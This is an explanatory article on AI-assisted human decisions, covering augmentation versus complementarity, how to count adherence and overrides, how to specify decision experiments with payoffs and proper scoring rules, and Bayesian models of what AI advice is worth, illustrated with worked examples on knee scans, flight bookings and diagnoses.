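# AI support for human decisions with a defined goal: when it helps, when it harms, and how to tell

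## What AI-assisted decisions are and what counts as an improvement

In an AI-assisted decision, a person sees an AI system's advice and then makes the final choice. Some doctors, judges, loan officers and sales forecasters work this way. Researchers study these decisions mainly through experiments in which people judge a set of cases with and without the advice. Names for the subject include human-AI decision making, human-AI collaboration and human-AI teaming. The main question is whether the decisions get better, and the answer depends on what they are compared with.

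Suppose a radiologist has to decide whether a knee scan shows a torn ligament. An AI answers "tear" or "no tear", and the radiologist may follow or reject its answer. The two may have different information. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that a diagnostic AI analyses the pixels of an image, while the radiologist may also have spoken to the patient or read the medical record. Surgery or a panel of specialists may later settle whether the ligament was torn. The actual state of the knee is the ground truth, which is needed to tell whether the advice helped.

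### Decisions that have a right answer

The knee scan is easy to score because there are two possible answers, one of them is correct, and everyone involved wants the correct one. A numerical estimate is as easy to score as a choice from a short list, because the error can be measured. If an appraiser values a house at 280,000 and it sells for 300,000, the estimate is off by 20,000.

Open-ended work is different because two good essays on the same subject may have nothing in common, and no later event shows which was right. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) therefore separate decision tasks, in which people choose among a finite set of options, from creation tasks, in which they produce open-ended content. About 85% of the results they collected came from decision tasks. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) drew a similar line in their survey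 of experiments, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, which left out co-creation, gaming and model debugging. The remaining tasks ranged from diagnosing disease and approving loans to predicting which students would drop out.

Their list also includes film recommendations and ratings of attractiveness, which are harder to defend as decisions with a ground truth because the only standard is somebody's taste. Lai and colleagues found that some studies of "recidivism prediction" had people predict any rearrest within two years, while others had them predict a violent rearrest, or the chance that a defendant would commit a crime or miss a court date. A judge could be good at one of these forecasts and poor at another, so the experimenter has to define the goal before counting right answers. Even then, a plain count treats a missed tear and a false alarm as equally bad, which few hospitals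 would accept.

### Two standards of improvement

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy, and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) calls it "complementary team performance". Usage varies somewhat across the field. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define complementarity as a final decision quality higher than without human involvement, so the team only has to beat the AI alone. The difference matters when the person is better than the AI, because a team could then meet their definition and still do worse than the person alone.

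An invented example shows how the two standards can differ. Suppose the radiologist and the AI each judge the same 100 scans. Both are right on 60, only the radiologist is right on 12, only the AI is right on 20, and neither is right on 8. Alone, the radiologist gets 72 right and the AI gets 80. Each scan has only two possible answers, so they agree on the 8 scans they both get wrong and disagree only on the 32 that one of them gets right.

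Now the radiologist sees the AI's answers and may revise her own. Assume that she never drops an answer the AI shares. Of the 20 scans on which the AI was right and she was wrong, she switches on 10. Of the 12 on which she was right and the AI was wrong, she switches on 4. Each disagreement ends in one of four ways:

| Outcome | Her first answer | AI's answer | What she does | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
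| Correct adherence | wrong | right | switches, ends right | 10 |
| Detrimental override | wrong | right | keeps hers, ends wrong | 10 |
| Corrective override | right | wrong | keeps hers, ends right | 8 |
| Detrimental adherence | right | wrong | switches, ends wrong | 4 |

Her final score is 60 + 10 + 8 = 78. This is six scans more than she scored alone, which is augmentation, but two fewer than the AI scored, so there is no complementarity.

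The table also explains both differences. Compared with her own 72, she gained 10 scans through correct adherence and lost 4 through detrimental adherence. Compared with the AI's 80, she gained 8 through corrective override and lost 10 through detrimental override. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves more generally that if people never abandon an answer they share with the AI, complementarity occurs exactly when correct adherences outnumber detrimental adherences and corrective overrides outnumber detrimental overrides. The radiologist meets the adherence condition but not the override condition.

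Campagner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a study in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first without help and then with advice from a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80%, and the radiologists with advice 77%. In 284 decisions the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the radiologists switched to the correct answer in only 46 of them. They kept their correct answer in 202 of the 223 decisions where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

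Campagner and colleagues describe such failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears away people's readiness to correct it. The knee counts fit that description badly. These radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements and caught nearly all the AI errors that they were placed to catch. They lost ground by turning down good advice. (In 12 other decisions they gave up an answer that the AI shared, nearly always to their cost, so the assumption in the invented example is a slight simplification.)

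Complementarity does occur. In another of the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures with a real AI tool. They were right 79% of the time alone and 88% of the time with its advice, while the AI alone was right 78% of the time. However, they judged only 12 X-ray images, so the study is weak evidence for any general claim.

### The same names for different counts

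Some studies use other names for the four outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, calls correct adherence "correct AI reliance" and detrimental adherence "over-reliance". Readers can easily translate these names, but are less likely to notice when two studies use the same name for different things.

The counts above require the person to give a first answer before seeing the advice. Many workplaces don't collect one. A radiologist, for example, may open a scan with the AI's answer already on the screen. Schoeffer and colleagues call this the concurrent set-up, and call the one with a first answer sequential. They prefer to study the concurrent set-up, partly because people who have already answered may cling to their first guess. In that set-up, "correct adherence" can only mean that the person ended with the AI's answer and it was right, so it includes all the cases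 the person would have got right anyway.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts its trials this way, by whether the participant followed the advice and whether the advice was correct. The AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. If every override of wrong advice led to a right answer, their accuracy was roughly 64%, about 11 points below the AI's. These counts are enough to compare participants with the AI, but establishing augmentation also requires a separate measurement of how people answer without advice.

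Agreement with the AI is uninformative for a related reason. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes that when a person's first answer matches the advice, we cannot infer whether they relied on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) warns against using the rate of agreement with the AI to measure how well people use it.

### When each standard matters

Whether the radiologist's 78 is a good result depends on whether the hospital may let the AI decide alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, or the hospital thinks it wrong to leave the diagnosis to a machine, the AI's 80 is not an option. The choice is then between 72 without the advice and 78 with it, so the advice is worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues defend augmentation as a measure for this reason, in settings where legal, ethical or safety concerns rule out full automation.

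If the hospital is free to automate but keeps the radiologist, it pays for the radiologist's time and gets two more scans per hundred wrong than the AI would alone. Complementarity is then the relevant standard, at least for accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues think most people who talk about the promise of human-AI systems have this standard in mind without saying so, since otherwise they would use the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The distinction matters in practice because the typical result falls between the standards. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), their newest synthesis, which covers generative AI, finds that people with AI on average beat people alone but do worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

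When a person is at least as accurate as the AI, any augmentation is also complementarity, because both then mean doing better than the person alone.

### How much better the pair could do

The radiologist, the AI or both had the right answer on 92 of the 100 scans, so someone who always chose correctly between them would score 92. The radiologist scored 78, which is 14 lower, because of 10 detrimental overrides and 4 detrimental adherences.

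Nobody can pick that well without already knowing the answers, but the figure shows how much there is to gain. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives a real example, using 3,957 items in six safety-relevant domains. The AI alone was right on 65.3%. Committees of people working without AI were right on a further 12.7% that the AI got wrong, so choosing perfectly between the two would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried giving people assistance and also tried routing each item to either the AI or people, but neither approach consistently achieved that gain. People with assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

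In a two-choice task, anyone who always accepts the answer when both parties agree can score at most 92. Numerical estimates have no such limit. If the appraiser estimates 280,000, the AI estimates 330,000 and the house sells for 300,000, the average of 305,000 is closer than either estimate. Hemmer and colleagues therefore split the possible gain in two. The "inherent" part comes from using the more accurate party's answer in each case, and the "collaborative" part comes from joint answers that are more accurate than either party's.

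### The dispute over what complementarity shows

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to the way the field uses complementarity as its gold standard. In the usual definition it is a yes-or-no property. Write L for the error of each party over a set of cases. The pair achieves complementarity if

L(person with AI) < min{ L(person), L(AI) },

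and otherwise it does not. The radiologist's error with advice is 0.22 and the AI's is 0.20, so the answer is no.

A measure like this leaves out a good deal. A team that scored 81 would pass just as a team that scored 92 would, regardless of how much extra time and training either needed. The comparison is also purely relative. On two-choice cases, a person who is right 52% of the time and an AI that is right 55% of the time would achieve complementarity at 58%, which is still too inaccurate for patient care. An overall gain may also hide a loss for some group of patients. And since the calculation needs the ground truth, the radiologist can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI on the scan in front of her. The result may also not hold once the software changes or she learns from experience.

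Ferrario and colleagues accept all of this but still want to keep the concept in a more modest role. They start from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Here the process consists of the doctor, the AI and the rules for using them together. A record of complementarity is then evidence that the process is reliable, and in particular that either party alone would have done worse. This evidence is defeasible, meaning that later facts can overturn it.

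Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, because a doctor who simply followed a perfect AI would be part of a very reliable process even though nobody could outperform that AI. The 58% team shows that it is not sufficient either. Other evidence also counts, including whether anyone has validated the arrangement under its real conditions of use, whether it meets the standards of the medical field, and who checks it after each update.

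The reply is sensible, but it answers a different question. The measure is still useless for a single scan. It now helps an outsider, such as a patient or a regulator, decide whether to accept what the doctor and the AI produce together. It gives no rule for weighing a good record against, say, poor monitoring, so two regulators with the same file could reasonably disagree. Campagner and colleagues also treat complementarity as evidence that other facts can override, but they want it joined to an account of who corrects whose errors. The knee study suggests they are right, because reporting only that there was no complementarity would have hidden that the radiologists' trouble lay in refusing good advice.

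Ferrario and colleagues offer a formula that addresses the complaint about size and cost. Let Δ be the gain over the better party, c the cost of the interaction, and λ the smallest gain per unit of cost that the institution will accept. The net gain is Δ − λc, and complementarity is "efficient" if this is positive. Suppose that after some training the radiologist switches on 16 of the 20 scans where she should and on only 3 of the 12 where she should not. She now scores 60 + 16 + 9 = 85, five more than the AI. If consulting the AI adds a minute per scan, the cost is 100 minutes. A hospital that requires at least 0.04 extra correct diagnoses per minute would calculate a net gain of 5 − 4 = 1 and have her consult the AI. A hospital that requires 0.06 would calculate −1 and let the AI decide alone, if the law allowed it. Ferrario and colleagues let each institution choose λ, provided it reports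 and justifies the figure.

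## Specifying the decision: outcomes, information, choices and payoffs

So far the radiologist's score has been a count of right answers, which ignores how serious each mistake is and what she could have known when she answered. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) defines a decision problem in a way that accounts for both. The definition combines statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, with information economics, which studies what information is worth to someone who has to choose.

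### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues give the example of a traveller who sees some details of a flight and an AI's prediction of whether it will run late, then decides whether to book it.

The *uncertain state*, written θ, is the fact that the traveller doesn't know yet and that affects the result. It is 1 if the flight runs late and 0 if it doesn't. Someone has to decide how many minutes count as late, or two people could score the same flight differently.

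The *signal*, v, is everything she sees about the case, such as the route, the departure time, the airline, its recent delays and the AI's prediction. The *joint distribution* π(v, θ) gives a probability for every combination of signal and state, so it captures how closely the two go together. Adding up over all signals gives the *prior*, which is the share of flights that run late regardless of what the traveller sees:

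p(θ) = Σ_v π(v, θ)

Her *choices* are to book (a = 1) or not to book (a = 0). Choices don't have to correspond one-to-one with states. For example, a doctor whose patient is either ill or healthy may be able to treat, wait or order another test.

A *scoring rule*, S(a, θ), gives the payoff for each choice in each state. Hullman and colleagues suggest these payoffs, which could be in dollars:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
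|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | 0.80 |

To find the best available decision, the traveller first updates the prior with Bayes' rule:

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ_θ′ π(v, θ′)

In words, q is the share of flights with this signal that turn out to be in state θ. She then weights each payoff by its probability and takes the choice with the highest total:

best choice = the a that maximises Σ_θ q(θ) · S(a, θ)

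Some invented numbers show the steps. Suppose she sees only the AI's prediction, and has a record of 100 past flights:

| AI's prediction | Ran late | On time | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| On time | 6 | 56 | 10% |

If q is the probability that the flight runs late, booking has an expected payoff of 0.5(1 − q) − q, or 0.5 − 1.5q. Not booking has an expected payoff of −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q, or −0.5 + 1.3q. Booking is better when q is below 1/2.8, about 36%. She should therefore book when the AI predicts an on-time flight and not when it predicts a late one. Without the AI she would have only the prior of 30%, which is below 36%, so she would do best to book every time.

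About one in ten of the flights the traveller books will still run late, but booking them was the best available decision. Hullman and colleagues make the same point about a person who takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry. The fair test is whether the choice had the highest expected payoff given the forecast. With this signal, the traveller can match her choice to the outcome on at most 80 flights in 100. A researcher who takes 100% as the target would therefore blame her for 20 mistakes that nobody could have avoided. Hullman and colleagues found several papers that set the target this way.

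Real signals have too many combinations to list. An experimenter can instead show participants a sample of past cases with their outcomes, as in the table above, and judge the participants only by what they could have learned from that sample.

### When the more accurate choice is the worse one

Suppose that missing a disease costs 10 and treating a healthy patient costs 1, while treating the ill and sending home the healthy cost nothing. If the probability of disease is p, leaving the patient untreated has an expected cost of 10p and treating has an expected cost of 1 − p. Treating is better when

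10p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/11, or about 9%.

More generally, the threshold is the cost of a needless treatment divided by the sum of the two costs.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% chance of disease. Treating them all means 80 needless treatments, for a total loss of 80 at 1 each. Treating none means 20 missed diseases, for a total loss of 200 at 10 each. Given the information available, treatment is the best decision for every patient, even though four in five are healthy. But a study that measured accuracy would score a doctor who treats everyone at 20% and a doctor who treats no one at 80%.

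This also affects how researchers judge the use of advice. If an AI's answer is "healthy" with 80% confidence and the doctor treats anyway, researchers who simply count overrides will usually record that she overrode correct advice. But treating was the right choice given these payoffs, and she may have fully agreed with the AI about the probability.

Which tool a hospital buys can depend on how it scores them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. Doctors using tool A miss 40 of the ill patients and needlessly treat 20 of the healthy ones. Doctors using tool B miss 10 and needlessly treat 150. Accuracy is higher with A, at 94% compared with 84% for B. But if a missed illness counts as 10 units of harm and a needless treatment as 1, total harm is lower with B, at 250 units compared with 420 for A.

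The result depends on the ratio of 10 to 1, which needs to be justified. At 3 to 1, the threshold rises to 25%, and the patients with a 20% chance of disease should go untreated. Reporting only accuracy amounts to choosing a ratio of 1 to 1, which also needs to be justified.

Forecasts need a different kind of payoff, because the answer is itself a probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and her score is the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. An honest report scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 100% scores 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A penalty equal to the squared error fixes this, because the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggerated one. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief.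 Hullman and colleagues recommend proper rules for any study in which participants report probabilities.

### What participants need to know

A researcher can define the problem perfectly and still not tell the participants what it is. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of the flight decision. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each mistake. The researchers tell them the AI is right 80% of the time and show a confidence figure with each prediction. Some participants also see which features of the flight led to the prediction. They follow wrong advice more often than the others, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

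Nobody has told the participants how often flights run late, and the best decision can depend on that rate. If both mistakes carry the same loss, a participant should avoid any flight that is more likely than not to be late. In the record above, where 30% of flights run late, a prediction of "late" is correct 63% of the time, so she should follow it. Suppose instead that only 5 flights in 100 run late, and the AI flags 4 of those along with 19 of the 95 that are on time. Its accuracy is still 80%, but only 17% of the flagged flights are late, so she should ignore the warning.

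Participants could use the confidence figure to resolve this if they knew what it was a probability of, but the researchers describe it only as the AI's "confidence in its prediction". In the first record, the AI is right 80% of the time overall, 63% of the time when its answer is "late" and 90% when its answer is "on time". A participant shown only "80%" can't tell whether it applies to all the AI's predictions, to those with the same answer or to this prediction in particular. Hullman and colleagues would have the researchers state the probability that this prediction, for a flight with these features, is correct.

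To check how often real studies meet the standard, they took 46 experiments published between 2018 and 2021 from Lai and colleagues' survey and asked whether a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision. This required a task with an uncertain state, enough information about how signals relate to states, and a rule that gave every response a clear score. Seven experiments fell outside the definition because they dealt with perceptions or tastes, such as reactions to music recommendations. The researchers in the other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

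Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information, and 3 of the 10 did so in only some of the conditions they compared. Another 25 did not, and 4 reported too little to judge. Researchers in only 7 of the 39 studies analysed the answers with the same scoring rule they had given participants. Hullman and colleagues also noticed that researchers often stated one accuracy for the AI and then showed participants cases on which its accuracy was different.

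The classification takes some judgement. Jessica Hullman gave the count as 6 of 35 in a blog post about an earlier draft, which excluded more of the studies. Most studies fail whichever count is used. The sample ends in 2021, so it can't show whether practice has improved since then.

The failing studies can still support some conclusions. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, and accuracy is higher with it, they can conclude that the AI raised accuracy. But because they didn't give participants the information needed to decide better, they can't conclude that people without the AI decided badly, or that those who followed wrong advice relied on it too much. The effect on accuracy is the more useful finding for someone deciding whether to introduce AI support, although the participants may each have guessed at a different goal. These studies provide much weaker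 support for explanations of why people perform worse than the AI.

The same caution applies to the radiologists in the knee study who turned down correct advice. Whether they should have accepted it depends on what they knew about the AI's accuracy at the time.

Some researchers leave details out on purpose, since people outside the laboratory also have to rely on their own experience. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants don't bring their real goals to an experiment. A traveller who studies a flight closely because she has a wedding to attend has no such reason in a study. If the goal is left open, participants guess at it, and there is no reason to think the resulting mixture of guesses resembles real behaviour.

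A related objection is that professionals already know how common a disease is, so a study need not tell them. Hullman and colleagues answer that a study that omits this information also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researcher's set of cases. A radiologist who is used to finding a tear in one knee out of ten may do badly on a test set where half the knees are torn, even if she misreads no scans. The objection is stronger when the test uses ordinary cases from her own clinic, because the rate she is used to then applies.

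### Easier measures that mislead

Measuring real decisions is slow and expensive, so researchers often use substitutes. One is a *proxy task*, an artificial exercise such as guessing what the AI will answer. Another is a questionnaire about whether people trust the system or like using it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both with a real decision.

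Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of them. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates with known fat content, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and guessed the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people decided for themselves whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate, and 65 of them had both advice and explanations.

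In the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In the real task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have chosen the explanation that users of the real system liked less. But the real users' preferences were also a poor guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong, since participants then answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% with the ingredient list.

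Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People guessing the AI's answer have to study its explanation, whereas people judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the advice. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task.

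The ratings were not always misleading. People trusted the AI more with explanations than without them, and they were also more accurate with them, at 74% against 68%. Nor did the two kinds of explanation differ significantly in overall accuracy. Preference pointed the wrong way only on the cases where the AI made a mistake, so how much this matters depends on what those mistakes cost. (Hullman and colleagues count this experiment among those that gave participants too little information. The comparison between explanations survives this, but the suggestion that people over-relied on the ingredient list does not.)

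Later researchers have increasingly measured what people do with advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, most from 2023 to 2025, that scored whether participants followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Twenty also collected ratings, mainly as a supplement. The review included only studies with behavioural measures, so it can't show how common these have become in the field. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, still finds many papers on explanations that test only whether people understand an explanation or find it intuitive. She wants anyone who proposes a new kind of explanation to name the decision it should improve.

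The problem of proxies has partly shifted from the tasks to the participants, who may stand in for the people who would normally make the decision. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were laypeople or online workers, and almost half of the studies used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. A layperson asked for a diagnosis does make a decision, but it may be a poor guide to what a doctor would do with the same advice.

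### Limits of the framework

The definition assumes that the person's choice doesn't change the state, but in medicine it often does. A reader who works on predicting when hospital patients will get worse commented under Jessica Hullman's post that ground truth in acute care is notoriously hard to define. If an alarm leads a nurse to act and the patient stays well, the record looks the same as if the alarm had been false. Bail has a similar problem, because a defendant who stays in jail can't miss a court date. Researchers can define the state as what would have happened if nobody had acted, but they can't observe it when somebody did.

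When specialists disagree about what counts as the correct answer, the simplest precaution is to score the results under each definition. If the AI helps under one definition and harms under another, no one can say whether the support works until that disagreement is settled.

Users and institutions may also want different things. Another reader, commenting on Hullman's discussion of explanations, pointed out that a radiologist who must answer for a decision may sensibly avoid advice she can't check, even if it is more accurate than the average expert. Suppose the hospital and the radiologist both weigh a needless treatment at 1, but the hospital weighs a missed disease at 10 and the radiologist, who could be sued, weighs it at 50. The hospital's payoffs then favor treatment when the chance of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%, and hers favor it above 1/51, or about 2%. If she treats a patient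 with a 5% chance of disease, the hospital's analyst records an error. The framework can be used with either set of payoffs, but it doesn't determine which set to use. More training in how to read the AI's advice would not change her decision, but changing who is liable might.

A complete specification can also describe the wrong decision. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment on election forecasts in which participants earn money if their candidate wins, voting is free and their votes don't affect the result. Voting and staying at home pay the same, so there is no best decision. If voting costs 25 cents, the best decision is always to stay at home, and the experiment can't be used to learn how forecasts affect real voters.

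Free-text advice raises a more technical difficulty, because nobody can list how often each possible paragraph goes with each outcome. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply the same framework to a choice of treatment and let the payoff depend on how a language model words its advice. They acknowledge that the best decision usually can't be observed directly, so they instead prompt language models to decide as a rational person would. The standard is therefore only as good as those models. Their experiment with people used medical exam questions and counted right and wrong answers.

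Some questions have no state to score a decision against. When people ask chatbots whether to leave a job or a partner, the answer depends on their values and on what would follow from each choice, but they will see only what follows from the choice they make. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies how people involve the AI in such questions, because no outcome could reveal over-reliance. It separates requests for a verdict from requests for help with thinking, such as a list of options or competing considerations. This can show how much of the judgement a person hands over, but not whether the person decided well, so the methods in the following sections don't cover these questions.

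### What to write down before a test

The entries on the right are invented for the knee scans. They include a third choice, a second scan, which has a loss of 0.5 in either state and always reveals a tear if there is one.

| Write down | Example |
|---|---|
| Which cases the test covers, and how common each state is | Adults with knee pain; 20% have a torn ligament |
| The state, and who or what settles it | Torn or intact, according to surgery or a panel of three specialists |
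| Cases whose state nobody will learn | Patients who never return; report their number |
| What the person sees and what the AI sees | Radiologist: scan, medical record and the AI's answer; AI: scan only |
| What the AI's answer means | The probability of a tear, checked against past scans from the same clinic |
| The choices | Operate, scan again or discharge |
| The payoff for each choice in each state | Missed tear −10; needless operation −1; second scan −0.5; otherwise 0 |
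| Whose payoffs these are | The hospital's, agreed with patients; list the doctor's liability separately |
| The best available decision at each probability | Discharge below 5%, scan again from 5% to 50%, operate above 50% |
| What participants will know | All of the above except the state of each knee |
| The main measure | Average payoff per patient, with accuracy and ratings of trust reported beside it |

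## Estimating whether a person and an AI together can beat either alone

A full trial of AI support is slow and expensive, but a hospital can predict much of the result from a few hundred cases that its radiologists and the AI have judged separately. It may find little to gain, or a lot to gain but only if radiologists know when to override the AI.

### What the disagreements must look like

In the example of the 100 knee scans, the two conditions for complementarity follow from what the scores have in common. The radiologist's score with advice and the AI's score both include the shared right answers and the correct adherences, so they differ only by the overrides. Her scores with and without advice both include the shared right answers and the corrective overrides, so they differ only by the adherences:

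gain over the AI = corrective overrides − detrimental overrides = 8 − 10 = −2

gain over the radiologist = correct adherences − detrimental adherences = 10 − 4 = 6

This holds however the radiologist reaches her decisions, as long as she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Campagner and colleagues also show that one condition is enough when we know which party is more accurate. If the AI is more accurate, correct adherences and detrimental overrides together outnumber corrective overrides and detrimental adherences. Rearranging these counts shows that the aided radiologist's gain over her own unaided score is larger than her gain over the AI. If she beats the AI with its help, she must therefore also beat her unaided score, so only the overrides need checking. If she is more accurate than the AI, only the adherences need checking.

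*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person working with a more accurate AI can beat their own unaided score by following every piece of advice. To beat the AI, the person's overrides must fix more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the AI improves. The radiologist keeps her answer on 8 of the 12 scans where only she is right (67%) and on 10 of the 20 where only the AI is right (50%), so she has some ability to tell when her answer is right. But because the AI is right in more of their disagreements, she would have to be more than 1.67 (20/12) times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one to beat it, and she is only 1.33 times as likely.

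If a different AI is right on 90 scans, including all but 6 of the 72 she gets right, then it is right on 24 scans that she gets wrong. The required ratio rises to 24/6, or 4. Her skill hasn't changed, but she has fewer AI errors to catch and more good advice that she could wrongly reject.

People sometimes change their answer even when the AI agrees with it. Campagner and colleagues account for this with a penalty equal to the number of shared right answers that people abandon minus the number of shared wrong answers that they correct. Both margins must then exceed this penalty rather than zero. The orthopaedists in the spinal study had a penalty of 6, well below their margins of 36 over the AI and 33 over their own first answers.

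### Broken-leg cases

Campagner and colleagues use the term "broken leg" for the fairly uncommon cases in which a person correctly recognises an error by the algorithm. They take the term from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. For example, if a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, a friend who knows that the man broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula.

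Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if people find real exceptions more often than they imagine them. The radiologist might read in the medical record that a surgeon has already repaired the ligament, which makes the scan misleading. If such facts expose 5 of the AI's 20 errors and she overrides only those, she scores 85, compared with 80 for the AI alone. If she also overrides 7 correct answers because of exceptions that aren't real, her score falls to 78, which is worse than following the AI throughout.

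A hospital therefore needs to know both whether its doctors have information the AI lacks and how often that information should change the decision. For example, a fact that lowers the probability of a tear from 90% to 70% shouldn't change the decision if the threshold for operating is 50%.

### What the advice is worth to a particular person

The counts show whether a pair succeeded without explaining why. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of AI advice into two parts:

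gain from the advice = value of what the AI adds − cost of misusing it

The value is the improvement that a perfectly rational person would get from the advice, compared with the best available decision on her own information. If v is the reduction in expected loss that some information makes possible, H is what the person knows and A is the AI's advice, then

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The value of advice to a rational person can't be negative, because they can always ignore it. The harm from misusing advice is the average distance between the best available decision and the one the person makes. Amin and colleagues prove that the effect of advice splits into this value and this harm for a family of losses that includes squared error and the logarithmic loss common in machine learning. When the harm is larger than the value, even informative advice makes decisions worse.

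An AI's own accuracy is a poor guide to its value for a given user. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the ill and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If treatment requires a probability above 50%, neither flag alone would lead to treatment. But if the doctor and the AI make their errors independently, two flags together raise the probability to 83%, which is enough to justify treatment.

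An AI that finds the same things in an X-ray as an expert does might be very useful to a novice but add almost nothing for the expert.

### Counting the same evidence twice

To use advice well, people need to know what it is based on as well as how accurate it is. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a blood test then comes back positive. Positive results are four times as common among people with the disease as among people without it (a likelihood ratio of 4). The result raises the odds of disease from 1:1 to 4:1, so the doctor now puts the probability at 80%. The AI, also starting from even odds, reports 80% too.

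If the AI's figure comes from independent evidence, such as a scan, the doctor should multiply the odds by 4 again, which gives 16:1, or 94%. If the AI has used only the same blood test, its report adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. A doctor who multiplies anyway wrongly arrives at 94%. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues chose to model it because several experiments have found it.

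Whether counting the test twice does any harm depends on the payoffs. Suppose the treatment is dangerous, so that a needless treatment has a loss of 9 and a missed disease has a loss of 1. The threshold for treating is then 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. At a true probability of 80%, treating has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.8. Without the AI, the doctor would have waited, which was the better choice. The AI's report was accurate, but it led her to treat, which raised the expected loss by 1.0 per patient. With a threshold of 70%, she would have treated with or without the AI, and counting the test twice would have done no harm.

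### Low, middle and high overlap

Amin and colleagues model the effects of this mistake as AI improves. The task is to estimate a number, such as a house price, with squared error as the loss. The person and the AI each have some of many separate, equally informative pieces of evidence, and each reports the average of theirs. The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person also has. The person knows how accurate each report is but treats the two as independent.

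Let h and a be the number of pieces that the person and the AI have, and let b be the worth, in the same units, of the background knowledge available to both. The expected errors are:

person alone: 1/(b + h)

AI alone: 1/(b + a)

person with AI: 1/(b + h + a) + 2λa/(b + h + a)²

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. The following table applies the formulas to a person who has 12 pieces of evidence and background knowledge worth another 12. Her error when working alone is set to 100. Working alone, an AI with 6 pieces of evidence has an error of 133, and one with 12 pieces has an error of 100.

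| Overlap | Her error with a 6-piece AI | Her error with a 12-piece AI | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 91 | 81 | Person with AI up to 24 pieces, then AI alone |
| Two thirds | 101 | 96 | Person alone up to 8, person with AI from 8 to about 13, then AI alone |
| Five sixths | 107 | 104 | Person alone up to 12, then AI alone |

In this model, even a weak AI helps if the person already knows less than half of the information it uses. As the AI uses more information, relying on it alone eventually becomes the better choice, although at 24 pieces it still lacks 4 of the person's 12. She could contribute those 4, but counting the other 8 twice would reduce accuracy by more than the 4 would add.

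The middle row contains the range in which an informative AI does harm. The 6-piece AI has 4 pieces that the person already knows and 2 that are new to her. A perfectly rational user would cut her error from 100 to 96.55, so the advice is worth 3.45 points. Misuse costs 4.78 points, which leaves her 1.33 worse off than with no advice. The advice starts to help only when

a > (b + h)(2λ − 1)

which here is 24 × 1/3, or 8 pieces. Between 8 and about 13 pieces there is complementarity.

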